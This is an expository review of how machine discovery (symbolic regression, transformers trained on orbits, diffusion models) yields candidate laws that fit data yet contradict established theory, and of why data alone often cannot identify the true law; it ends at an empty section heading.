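# Hypotheses that fit the data but contradict established theory: how machine discovery produces them and how to screen them before testing

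## What these outputs are and why they are screened

Machine discovery uses computer programs to search data for patterns and propose scientific results, such as an equation linking two measured quantities, a crystal nobody has made, or a statement about what causes a disease. Programs now produce these untested proposals, called candidates, much faster than laboratories can test them. Theory-contradicting outputs are candidates that fit the available data but contradict background knowledge, meaning established axioms, laws, databases and literature. To catch them, researchers run checks that take few resources before laboratory testing, but these checks are sometimes wrong.

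A small example comes from adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, took published measurements of isobutane on silicalite, a porous form of silica, and had a program look for formulas giving the amount of gas on the surface, q, at each gas pressure, p. Under the tightest limit on adjustable constants, the closest fit was

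q = (p + 3) / (0.584p + 4.01)

This formula is within about 10 percent of every measurement, while another from the same search, q = p / (0.709p + 0.157), is off by as much as 51 percent. But at p = 0 the better-fitting formula gives q ≈ 0.75, which means the surface would still hold more than two-fifths of its capacity with no gas above it. This contradicts thermodynamics, because at zero pressure every molecule must leave the surface. The other formula correctly gives q = 0 at zero pressure.

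The same program also found a formula with more constants that starts from zero and rises to about 0.73 at a pressure of 0.1. Above that pressure, the two formulas stay within about 5 percent of each other. The first formula can fit well despite being so wrong at zero because nearly all of the disagreement is at very low pressures.

Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System*, ran a different program, PySR, on isobutane in silicalite and got a formula of the same shape. Across four adsorption datasets, with no penalty for breaking the law, only 2.2 to 6.2 percent of the formulas PySR generated passed the zero-pressure check. For another program, the Bayesian Machine Scientist, the share was 16 to 37 percent. These figures count every formula the search tried, including those that fit poorly, so they don't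 measure how often a well-fitting formula breaks the law.

### Equations, structures and sentences

Candidate equations mostly come from symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, the researcher picks the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the numbers. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. PySR keeps a population of formulas, alters them at random, swaps pieces between them, and favours those that combine low error with short length. The list of permitted operations and the penalty on length give the search an inductive bias, a preference for certain kinds of function when the data leave the choice open. This bias may have nothing to do with physics. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) report from a Royal Society meeting, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, that a good fit between the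 data points does not guarantee that a formula behaves sensibly beyond them or is physically plausible.

Generative models produce candidate structures such as molecules, proteins and crystals. They learn the statistical distribution of their training examples and draw new examples from it. One common type, the diffusion model, learns to remove noise added to real structures. It can then start from noise alone and produce a structure that resembles the training examples without copying any of them.

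Written hypotheses come from language models. *Genesis* (2024), a paper on automating research in systems biology, describes the output of such a model as the most likely string of text given the input and the training data. Likely text can be false. The paper suggests that some hallucinations may be probable new hypotheses that a laboratory can test, which is reasonable, but the tests cost money.

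### Misfit, contradiction, underivability and falsehood

A candidate can fail to fit the data, contradict the theory, fail to follow from the theory, or be false. These problems are easy to confuse, and a check for one can miss the others. A formula is derivable if someone can prove it from the stated axioms of a background theory. In the table, "theory" means the axioms or rules the researchers wrote down.

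| Candidate | Fits the data | Consistent with the theory | Derivable | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isobutane formula that leaves gas at zero pressure | Yes | No | No | No |
| One-site Langmuir formula for isobutane | Badly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Langmuir formula for methane on mica, one axiom missing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| BET formula, under a rule that loading never falls | Yes | No | No | Yes, within its range |
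| "Moving clocks keep normal time", checked with everyday clocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The chemist Irving Langmuir assumed that a surface has a fixed number of sites, that each site holds at most one molecule, and that at equilibrium molecules arrive as fast as they leave. A formula of the form q = p / (ap + b) follows from these assumptions. The rival isobutane formula has this form, so it can be derived from them, but it still fits the data badly. The assumptions describe a surface with one kind of site, whereas a model with two kinds describes isobutane in silicalite well.

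If a formula can't be derived from a theory, the theory may only be incomplete. Cornelio and colleagues deleted one of Langmuir's axioms, the one that fixes how fast molecules leave the surface, and their theorem prover could no longer prove his formula. The remaining axioms allow cases in which the formula is wrong, such as one where the surface holds 1 unit of gas and the formula gives two-thirds. They also allow cases in which the formula is right, so it doesn't contradict them. If a theory is complete and consistent, only one function can be derived from it and every other function contradicts it, but few theories outside textbook physics are that complete.

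The BET formula, which describes gas adsorbing in several layers, contradicts a rule without being false. Fox and colleagues set a rule that the amount adsorbed never decreases as pressure rises, at any positive pressure. The formula violates this rule because it breaks down at the pressure where the vapour turns to liquid, but chemists intend it only for lower pressures. The rule was too broad, and the team warns that wrong constraints can keep a search from finding anything outside its designers' assumptions. This objection applies to filters in general.

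In the clock example, by contrast, Cornelio's team replaced Einstein's axiom that the speed of light is constant with a "Newtonian" one, on which light from a moving source travels faster. The prover confirmed that the new axioms do not contradict one another. They imply that moving clocks do not slow down, which atomic clocks have shown to be false. But at 100 kilometres an hour the slowing is only about four parts in 10^15. A researcher with ordinary clocks would find that the false law fits the data and follows from the theory, and no consistency check would reveal the error.

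False laws can also fit the data better than a true one. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, searched for formulas linking the accelerations observed in galaxies to those that the visible matter would produce. One proposed explanation is modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), which changes the laws of motion at very low accelerations. After testing the search on artificial data generated from MOND, they concluded that it could not be expected to recover the MOND formula. A follow-up, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), reports that many formulas fit the real galaxies better than MOND's do, and that this would be expected even if MOND were true. The measurements cover too narrow a range and are too uncertain to identify the true formula.

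### Hallucination

To call an output a hallucination is to say that it is plausible but wrong and that the model itself produced the error. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) sets three conditions for hallucination in generative models used in science. First, the output misrepresents its target when read in the standard way for outputs of that kind. Second, the misrepresentation is "non-strategic", meaning that it is accidental and not a deliberate simplification made to keep a model tractable. Third, it arises from the model's own generative activity, not from the training data or the input.

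AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules they bind, provides a clear example of hallucination. Some stretches of protein have no stable shape, but the model may assign them a compact fold anyway. If it had copied a wrong structure from its training data, that would be an error but not a hallucination. A hallucination also does not have to contradict any physical law, since a compact fold can be physically possible and still be wrong for that stretch.

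Under this account, an output is judged against the phenomenon rather than the training data. Some machine-learning researchers instead count an output as a hallucination when it falls where real data are very rare. Rathkopf objects that a genuine discovery may fall there too, and a filter based on that definition would discard it. The objection seems right, but nobody can apply the better definition without already knowing a good deal about the phenomenon.

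Rathkopf argues that better models will still hallucinate. There are about 10^130 possible protein chains of 100 amino acids, and no realistic training set constrains more than a tiny part of such a space, so a model that goes beyond its examples will sometimes be wrong. Real examples also tend to lie in separate clusters, and a model that blends smoothly between clusters will sometimes produce an output in the gap, where nothing real exists. Neither argument establishes how often this happens, which a laboratory needs to know.

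Not every hallucination does damage. An April 2025 draft of the same paper singled out "corrosive" hallucinations, accidental misrepresentations that mislead in substance and that researchers cannot systematically anticipate. The draft held that these are not inevitable. The 2026 version treats hallucination in general as inevitable and leaves the tendency to mislead out of its definition. The two positions are compatible because hallucinations that researchers can anticipate are not corrosive. For example, AlphaFold 3 attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure, and low scores mark the stretches without a stable shape. A biologist who sees a low score discounts the predicted fold, which could otherwise send a project in the wrong direction for months.

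### The ladder of tests

The tests a candidate may face can be ranked by the effort they require. The easiest is a consistency check, which determines whether the candidate violates something already known, such as the fact that there is zero gas at zero pressure. Computer algebra can often do this in moments, although Fox and colleagues found that checking every formula during a search made the search about ten times slower.

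The next level is a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation or experiment. For molecules and crystals, the level above that is a calculation with density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical approximation for computing their energy. Solving the exact equations requires tracking all the electrons jointly, which is infeasible for all but small systems. DFT instead works with the density of electrons at each point in space and approximates the hardest part of their interaction, so a surrogate trained on DFT results also learns DFT's errors. The computed energy helps chemists judge whether a proposed crystal would hold together or break down into other compounds.

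Someone then has to make and measure whatever was proposed. A laboratory experiment needs materials, instruments and skilled people. A clinical trial also needs patients, often over years, and has to satisfy ethical limits that don't apply to computation.

Screening uses a quick check to decide which candidates go on to verification, which takes more time and resources because it requires an experiment, a high-accuracy simulation or a full proof. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 candidates are true, a base rate of 1 percent. A screen that passes 90 percent of the true candidates and 10 percent of the wrong ones lets through 90 true candidates and 990 false positives. The laboratory now runs 1,080 tests instead of 10,000, and its hit rate (or precision), the share of passing candidates that verification confirms, is about 8 percent. The other 10 true candidates are false negatives,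 and the laboratory won't discover that they are true because it won't test them.

Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that the upper part of this ladder has become the bottleneck of science. They use "verification" more broadly, for any check of a hypothesis against theory or data. In their account, theory used to guide scientists to a modest number of hypotheses, and experiments could keep up. Generative models have made hypotheses abundant while most checking still depends on slow work by experts. Past that point, extra hypotheses lengthen the queue without speeding up discovery, unless the checking also becomes faster. Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, puts the same case for a general audience: laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the rate of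 machine-generated ideas. (Cory-Wright is a co-author of the longer paper, so this is one argument and not two.)

The logic is sound, but the historical evidence supports only part of it. The paper cites the claim of arsenic-based life, which other laboratories spent years trying to replicate before giving up, and Walter Adams's flawed 1924 measurement of gravitational redshift, which critics held against Einstein's theory for decades. Humans made both mistakes without any flood of machine output, so these cases show how much harm a wrong claim can do, but not how much the queue of claims awaiting tests has grown. The paper also notes that in drug discovery and materials science, "discovery" often means only that someone has proposed a promising compound, so a count of announced discoveries may largely be a count of candidates.

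How much early checks can help depends on the field. Physics has formal laws, so a program can test a formula against them before anyone runs an experiment, though the laws are incomplete because physicists have not yet reconciled quantum mechanics with gravity. Theories in biology are less formal and depend more on context. No short list of equations can rule out a hypothesis beforehand, so a biologist usually has to alter a gene or watch an animal. Medical theories are mostly about probabilities in populations. A drug that helps most patients may fail in one without contradicting the theory, so researchers need randomised trials or, where those are impractical, observational studies and pooled analyses of earlier data. Early checks are therefore weakest in medicine, where the final test is the most expensive.

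## Why data alone leave false laws standing

Better measurements at very low pressures would reveal the error in the isobutane formula that predicts gas on the surface at zero pressure. For some systems, however, a false law fits even perfect measurements, with no noise and no gaps, exactly as well as the true one.

### An oscillator with many laws

Take a weight on a frictionless spring. Let x be its displacement and v its velocity, in units that make the mass and the stiffness equal to 1. It obeys

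x' = v, v' = -x

where the prime means the rate of change over time. Its energy is H = (x² + v²)/2, and this stays constant because dH/dt = xx' + vv' = xv - vx = 0. On a graph of v against x, the weight therefore goes round a circle forever, and a larger energy means a larger circle.

Suppose someone records one such motion, with energy E, perfectly and for as long as they like. A search program could then propose

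x' = v, v' = -x + k(H - E)v

for any number k. On the recorded motion H equals E, so the extra term is zero and the altered law matches the data at every instant. A longer recording does not help, because the weight only retraces its circle.

The altered law has zero error on the data but contradicts the conservation of energy. When the energy H differs from the recorded energy E, the law gives dH/dt = k(H - E)v², so H changes over time. If k is positive, a swing slightly larger than the recorded one grows without limit and a slightly smaller one dies away. If k is negative, every swing drifts towards the recorded size, as a clock's pendulum does.

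A second recording, at a different energy, rules out this particular law. But if the energies are E₁ and E₂, the term k(H - E₁)(H - E₂)v is zero on both circles, so the two recordings cannot rule it out. Including one such factor for each recording gives a term that is zero on any finite number of them.

### When a trajectory is enough

Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?* They call a system discoverable within a class of equations if it has a trajectory (a path through its possible states), or a finite set of them, that only one member of the class fits. They prove that if a system of analytic equations has a non-constant global analytic conserved quantity, every one of its trajectories also fits other analytic equations. The proof works as it did for the spring. If the conserved quantity g has the value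 c on the trajectory, then g - c is zero all along it but not everywhere else, so adding a multiple of g - c to the true equations gives different equations that fit equally well.

A function is analytic if it equals its own power series near every point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. The values of an analytic function on one small region determine it everywhere. Even so, the theorem shows that more than one analytic law often remains possible. If the law need only be continuous, a bump can be added wherever the trajectory never goes, so a single trajectory identifies the law only if it passes arbitrarily close to every possible state.

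"Non-constant" excludes trivial quantities such as the number 7, which every system conserves. "Global" means the quantity has a value at every state. Near any state that isn't at rest, every smooth system has some quantity that stays constant for a while, so without the "global" condition the theorem would wrongly cover every system. The rivals are all analytic equations, and a smaller class of equations may contain no rival.

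The theorem does not apply to the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables. The system's trajectory never repeats and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the Lorenz attractor, a set whose fractal dimension is about 2.06. If two analytic laws both fit the trajectory, their difference is zero along it and therefore, by continuity, on the whole attractor. But an analytic function of three variables that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of dimension 2 or less. Because the attractor's dimension is greater than 2, the two laws must be identical. The same argument probably holds for other chaotic systems (the estimate for one of them, the Rössler system, is 2.01), but proving it requires a strict lower bound on the dimension, and mathematicians have few of those.

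The paper's subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, is a stronger claim than its theorems support. A frictionless double pendulum is chaotic, but it conserves energy, so no trajectory can single out its law among all analytic ones. A damped oscillator, one of the paper's own examples, isn't chaotic, but as it spirals in to rest it crosses every line through the resting point infinitely often, which is enough to determine its law. Whether a trajectory determines the law depends on how much of the space of states it explores, and chaos is one reliable way to explore a lot of it.

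The team also trained models on Lorenz-96, a simplified atmosphere with an adjustable driving force. The models began to predict states outside their training range just as the force became strong enough to make the system chaotic. Most test problems in this field are chaotic, so published success rates may overstate how well the methods work. Engineers usually design machines to avoid chaos. The team suggests that this helps explain why machine learning has done well on weather and less well in engineering, while accepting that the amount of data and other factors also matter.

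### How assumptions restore a unique law

If a physicist knows that the force on the weight depends only on its position, so that v' = f(x), then one recording is enough to determine f. The recording gives f(x) = -x at every position between the two turning points, and rigidity extends this to all positions.

Knowing that H is conserved helps less than one might expect. The law

x' = v(1 + k(H - E)), v' = -x(1 + k(H - E))

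conserves H and fits the recording perfectly, but for positive k it makes larger swings faster, which is false for this spring. A check for energy conservation would pass it. To remove it, the physicist must also insist that x' = v, which is simply what velocity means. Conservation then requires v(v' + x) = 0, which leaves only v' = -x.

Shumaylov and colleagues prove a result of this kind using the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each rate of change responds to each variable. A system with a known conservation law becomes discoverable, under a further technical condition, if researchers admit only equations whose Jacobian is symmetric or skew-symmetric. Their example is the same oscillator with a skew-symmetric Jacobian. Skew symmetry is a very strong assumption in two dimensions, where the only equations that satisfy it are x' = av + b and v' = c - ax. These describe steady rotation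 about a point and leave only three numbers to determine from the recording.

Symbolic regression also relies on assumptions, through its list of permitted terms. If the list allows only x, v and constants, only one law fits the recording, but if it also allows squares, v' = -x + k(H - E) fits too.

The problem also affects equations for quantities that vary in both space and time, such as heat in a metal bar. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) prove in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* that, as the measurements become complete and noiseless, their method finds a law that fits them. If several laws fit, it finds one with the smallest complexity penalty. To conclude that this is the true law, they must also assume that no other law fits.

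In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2026) study whether algorithms can learn a system's characteristic frequencies and decay rates from data, which seems easier than finding its equation. They construct systems on which no sequence of algorithms can do this with a success rate above 50 percent, even with unlimited data and random choices. They also give conditions, common in physical systems, under which their own algorithms converge, so this failure, too, depends on what a researcher can assume about the system.

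### Noise

Real measurements are noisy, which adds a separate problem. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked how much noise makes a true formula impossible to recover. They score each formula by its description length, the amount of information needed to state the formula and then the data's deviations from it. Apart from a constant, this is approximately

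(N/2) ln s² + ((k + 1)/2) ln N - ln p

where N is the number of data points, s² is the formula's mean squared error, k is the number of adjustable constants in it, and p is its prior probability, meaning how plausible its form was before anyone saw the data. The team sets p according to how often each operation appears in a collection of real equations. The formula with the shortest description is also the most probable one given the data.

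Their argument compares the true formula with a trivial rival, "y is constant". Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and δ² the variance of the true formula's values over the range of the data. The true formula fits better, which shortens its description by (N/2) ln(1 + δ²/σ²). But it has more constants and a less common form, which lengthens the description by ((k - 1)/2) ln N + Δ, where Δ is the extra information needed to state its form. As the noise grows, the saving shrinks while the cost stays the same. For large N, they become equal at about

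σ = √( Nδ² / (2Δ + (k - 1) ln N) )

Above this noise level, the constant describes the data better than the true formula does, and no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. This level is an upper limit, because some other wrong formula may describe the data better than the true one at a lower noise level.

The team tested the argument on two formulas drawn from their prior, each with two input variables between -2 and 2. They generated datasets of 25 to 400 points with Gaussian noise. For one formula, they made 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level.

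| Standard deviation of the noise | Result for that formula, with 100 points |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.6 | The true formula has the shortest description in every dataset |
| About 0.6 to 2 | Some wrong formulas beat it in some datasets |
| Above 2 | Wrong formulas beat it in virtually every dataset |
| Above about 3 | Most of the formulas that the search samples are trivial, such as a constant |

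The transition came close to the predicted level for both formulas and at every dataset size. The equation also implies that quadrupling the data roughly doubles the tolerable noise, so any finite noise is tolerable with enough data. This applies only if the measurements cover states where the competing formulas differ, and the spring recording does not cover such states.

The claim that no method can do better holds on average, when true formulas occur as often as the prior assumes. A chemist with a theoretical reason to expect a certain form would give it a higher prior probability, which lowers Δ and raises the tolerable noise. Background knowledge can therefore make a formula learnable from data that would otherwise be too noisy.

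In the tests, wrong formulas still predicted well at high noise because their errors were small compared with the noise. Good predictions on fresh measurements are therefore weak evidence that a formula is true. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a similar case, in which programs found formulas that explained nearly all the variation in a dataset but failed to find the correct one, probably because of noise.

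### Progress with scarce and noisy data

The search for laws of motion is especially sensitive to noise because these laws involve rates of change, which instruments rarely measure directly. Most programs estimate the rates from differences between successive measurements, which amplifies the noise. Smoothing helps, but it also makes the data look more reliable than they are, so the search puts too much weight on the smoothed values and fits chance patterns in them.

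*Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds equations without estimating rates of change. The program computes the values each proposed equation predicts over time and compares them with the raw measurements. The researchers tested it on the logistic equation for population growth and the Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey, using 40 noisy datasets for each setting. It recovered the exact equations at high noise levels and sometimes from only tens of data points. Versions of SINDy, a widely used method that builds equations from a fixed list of terms, came fairly close to the right equations but rarely found them exactly once the list went beyond squares and products of two variables. The new method also fails when there is enough noise, but it tolerates much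 more than versions that estimate rates of change.

The team then applied the program to 169 sets of growth measurements from six species of bacteria, and it proposed

dB/dt = rB(1 + c₀(c₁B e^(c₂B))^(B³))

where B is the size of the population and the other letters are constants that vary with the species and the food. This equation has a shorter description length than the standard logistic and Gompertz models, even though it is more complicated. On data held back for testing, however, its error was not significantly lower than the logistic model's. The exponent B³ is also suspicious. It contains no adjustable constant, so the equation would change its form if biologists measured the population in different units. The equation may be a good summary of these growth curves, but that is not much reason to treat it as a law of growth.

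*Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* (Bomarito and a co-author, 2025) also reports less overfitting on noisy data when a program estimates probabilities for many formulas instead of keeping only the best fit.

### Chance fits in large searches

Noise lets some wrong formulas fit the data by chance, and the more formulas a program tries, the more likely it is to find one. Suppose each wrong formula has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a noisy dataset closely enough to look convincing. If a program tries a million independent wrong formulas, the chance that at least one matches is 1 - (1 - 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. With ten million, it is above 99.99 percent. Real formulas are not independent, since many are nearly identical, but the number of possible formulas grows at least exponentially with their length.

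More data can offset a larger search. Each additional measurement multiplies a wrong formula's chance of surviving by roughly the same fraction, so a search ten times larger needs only a fixed number of extra points. Kocabay, Akkuş and Yalçın (2026) argue in *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* that the number of formulas is the wrong thing to count. They prove a limit on the gap between a formula's error on the data and its expected error on fresh data. The limit grows with how deeply the formula nests its operations and how steep those operations are, and shrinks with the square root of the number of data points.

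Their result offers limited reassurance, because the full limit also depends on the number of permitted operations. With six operations that take up to two inputs each, every extra level of nesting multiplies the limit by about 17, even if no operation is steeper than a line of slope 1. Three extra levels multiply it by nearly 5,000, and offsetting that would take about 24 million times as much data. In the team's experiments the actual gap did tend to rise with depth and steepness, so the limit may describe the trend correctly but be far too loose as a guarantee. The limit also applies only when the fresh data come from the same source as the old, and the altered spring law fits fresh measurements of the recorded motion with no error.

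### What a complexity penalty can and cannot fix

Programs usually guard against chance fits by penalising complexity, but this works only if they apply the penalty sensibly. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) generated data from the constant 31 plus noise, using 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four noise levels. With its default settings, PySR selected a complicated formula every time, even with 1,000 points and little noise, whereas the Bayesian Machine Scientist, which minimises description length, always selected a constant.

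The failure came from how PySR selects a formula. It lists the best formula at each level of complexity and selects the one where a little more complexity reduces the error most sharply. A constant is the simplest possible formula, so PySR has nothing simpler to compare it with and can never select it. A program with this rule will therefore report a relationship even when none exists.

Description length has a better justification. A formula with many constants may fit well for one set of values and badly for almost all others. Since nobody knows the right values in advance, probability theory requires averaging over all of them, which gives the penalty of ((k + 1)/2) ln N. The form of the formula needs its own penalty because complex formulas vastly outnumber simple ones, so treating all formulas as equally likely would mean assuming in advance that the true one is probably complex.

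Not every version of the penalty covers both the constants and the form of a formula. According to *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, an early program called STROGANOFF penalized only constants, yet its formulas became both shorter and more accurate. Exhaustive symbolic regression, which tries every formula up to a certain length, penalizes the form as well. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* reports that this method found many functions that beat the standard ones for gravity in galaxies, the expansion of the universe, and the field thought to have driven the universe's early inflation. The penalty ranks these functions but doesn't show which of them is true.

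Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that this is normal for real data. Near the noise limit, formulas that describe the data in quite different ways can have almost equal description lengths. They recommend averaging the predictions of many formulas, which is sensible for forecasting but doesn't help someone who wants to know the law.

A complexity penalty also ignores physics unless someone builds it into the prior. The isobutane formula that leaves gas at zero pressure has only one more constant than its rival. With 20 data points, for example, an extra constant adds about 1.5 units of description length, whereas halving the typical error removes about 14. A formula that violates thermodynamics can therefore easily score better than its rival if it fits the data more closely.

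Finally, when two laws fit the data equally well, a penalty always selects the simpler one, whether or not it is true. That choice is correct for a frictionless spring, but it would be wrong for a clock's pendulum that follows the altered law with a negative k, if the recording begins after the swing has settled. The data would form the same circle, so the penalty would still select the frictionless spring. More recordings of the settled motion would never correct the mistake. A researcher could correct it by knowing that the clock has a mechanism driving the pendulum, or by pushing the pendulum and watching the swing return to its old size.

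## What neural networks learn in place of the law

Symbolic regression at least gives a researcher a formula to read and check. A neural network stores what it learns in millions of numerical weights, and accurate predictions don't show whether those weights contain anything like a law. Planetary orbits make a good test because astronomers could predict them before they knew the law behind them. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from ellipses, and Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems.

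### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions of planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded each as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token, like a word in a vocabulary. The network had 109 million weights. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

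The team devised an inductive bias probe to find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics. Many functions can fit a small dataset, so the ones a network learns from it show the network's inductive bias. In Newton's mechanics, the future of an orbit depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network works from the state, it should give similar predictions for two orbits in similar states after it is fine-tuned (trained a little further) to predict a new quantity that also depends only on the state.

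The team built 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with a different linear function of the state as the quantity to predict, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. For any two orbits, x₁ and x₂, they then calculated

average over the copies of (m(x₁) - m(x₂))²

where m(x) is a copy's prediction for orbit x. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The two sets of results should have risen and fallen together, but they didn't. The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

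The team next fine-tuned the network on the true gravitational force at 1 percent of the points along the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran PySR on its predictions, using five random samples of 1,000 points. Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

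| Sample | Formula PySR found for the force (true law: m₁m₂/r²) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r - 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulations, the second is nearly constant. By contrast, when PySR ran on the predictions of an oracle that averaged the two most similar known states, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

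The network did not apply Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A simpler explanation is that its predictions follow no short formula, so PySR fits chance patterns that change with the sample, as it does when noise hides a true formula.

The comparison may look unfair because the oracle receives the masses, while the transformer sees only positions, which don't reveal the mass of a planet much lighter than its star. Such a planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass. The team partly made up for this by including two known force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they also scaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter, and the network still did badly. They then repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose motions should reveal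 both masses. This time PySR found m₁e^(-r), which correctly decreases with distance but is still the wrong law.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Several types of network learned to predict the next move, and their top prediction was legal about 90 percent of the time. When the team fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training on next moves rewards a network for telling two boards apart only if the difference affects the next move. Similarly, a network can extend an elliptical orbit from the path so far without calculating any force.

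### Is the failure inherent?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the trained network that Vafa's group had published, they found that the linear combination of the 768 numbers that best matched the true coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. In this distorted map, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or 1/r².

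In a simpler test on sine waves, the error of the map followed

1 - R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With very large datasets the improvement slowed, so more data might not be a practical solution.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because the map is already in the input. Vafa's team had found that they worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions. These errors sometimes sent the predicted planet into the star. Liu's team added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every dataset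 size.

Even then, the network learned Kepler's description rather than Newton's. When it could use the last 100 positions, the parameters of the ellipse could be read from its internal activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When the team limited it to the last two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable (0.999) and the ellipse only roughly so. The reason is that over a short time step h, a planet's position x obeys

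x(t + h) ≈ 2x(t) - x(t - h) + h²a

where a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so to do better than a straight line the network needs something equivalent to the acceleration, which gravity determines from the current position.

Transformers can therefore avoid this failure, but the solution relied on already knowing Newton's law. The team chose a window of two positions because Newton's equation is second-order, meaning it involves acceleration. If they had chosen the window by prediction error, they would have picked a longer one, because networks with longer windows predicted more accurately. Their simulations also gave every star the same mass. In Vafa's data the star's mass varied, and it can't be inferred from two positions, so the same window would probably not have been enough.

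Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the inductive bias probe because fine-tuning alters the network being tested. They repeated the orbit experiment with the weights unchanged, fitting a linear formula that predicts the force from the network's internal activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. The team attributes this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

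This is good evidence that fine-tuning can destroy information about force, but not that the network used force to predict orbits. A correlation of 0.91 also leaves at least 17 percent of the variation unexplained, and the linear formula needed the true forces as training data, which a scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't have. Laboratories often adapt networks by fine-tuning them, so the damage matters in practice even if the original network contained the right information.

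### Samples between clusters

Diffusion models, which turn noise into structures step by step, can produce impossible outputs for a different reason. They rely on the score function,

s(x) = d(ln p(x))/dx

where p(x) is the probability density of the data. The score points towards more probable values, and the model uses it to decide how to adjust a sample at each step.

Suppose half the data lie close to 1 and half close to 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true score is then about -190 at 1.49 and +190 at 1.51, so it pushes a sample strongly towards the nearer cluster. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions and to replace this jump with a gentler slope. The learned score is then too weak near the middle, and some samples stay between the clusters.

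Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a cluster of probable values. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points in clusters around 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million samples. Some samples fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. There were fewer of these stray samples when the model had more training data or the clusters were further apart. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, they appeared only between nearest neighbours. They disappeared when the learned score was replaced with the exact one, which is strong evidence that the smoothing caused them.

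The team then moved to images. In one dataset, each picture could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. About 5 percent of the generated pictures broke this rule. Here the blending occurred in the network's internal representation, where pictures with two squares lay between pictures with a square at the top and pictures with one at the bottom. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra or missing fingers. The team attributes this to the same mechanism but couldn't repeat the decisive test, because nobody knows the exact score for photographs of hands.

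In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) directly varied the smoothness of the learned score by changing the penalty on large weights. With a heavier penalty, the score became smoother and more samples fell between clusters. For images of hands, the error in the score was also related to the share of bad images, but less closely (R² = 0.44).

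### Filtering and sharpening

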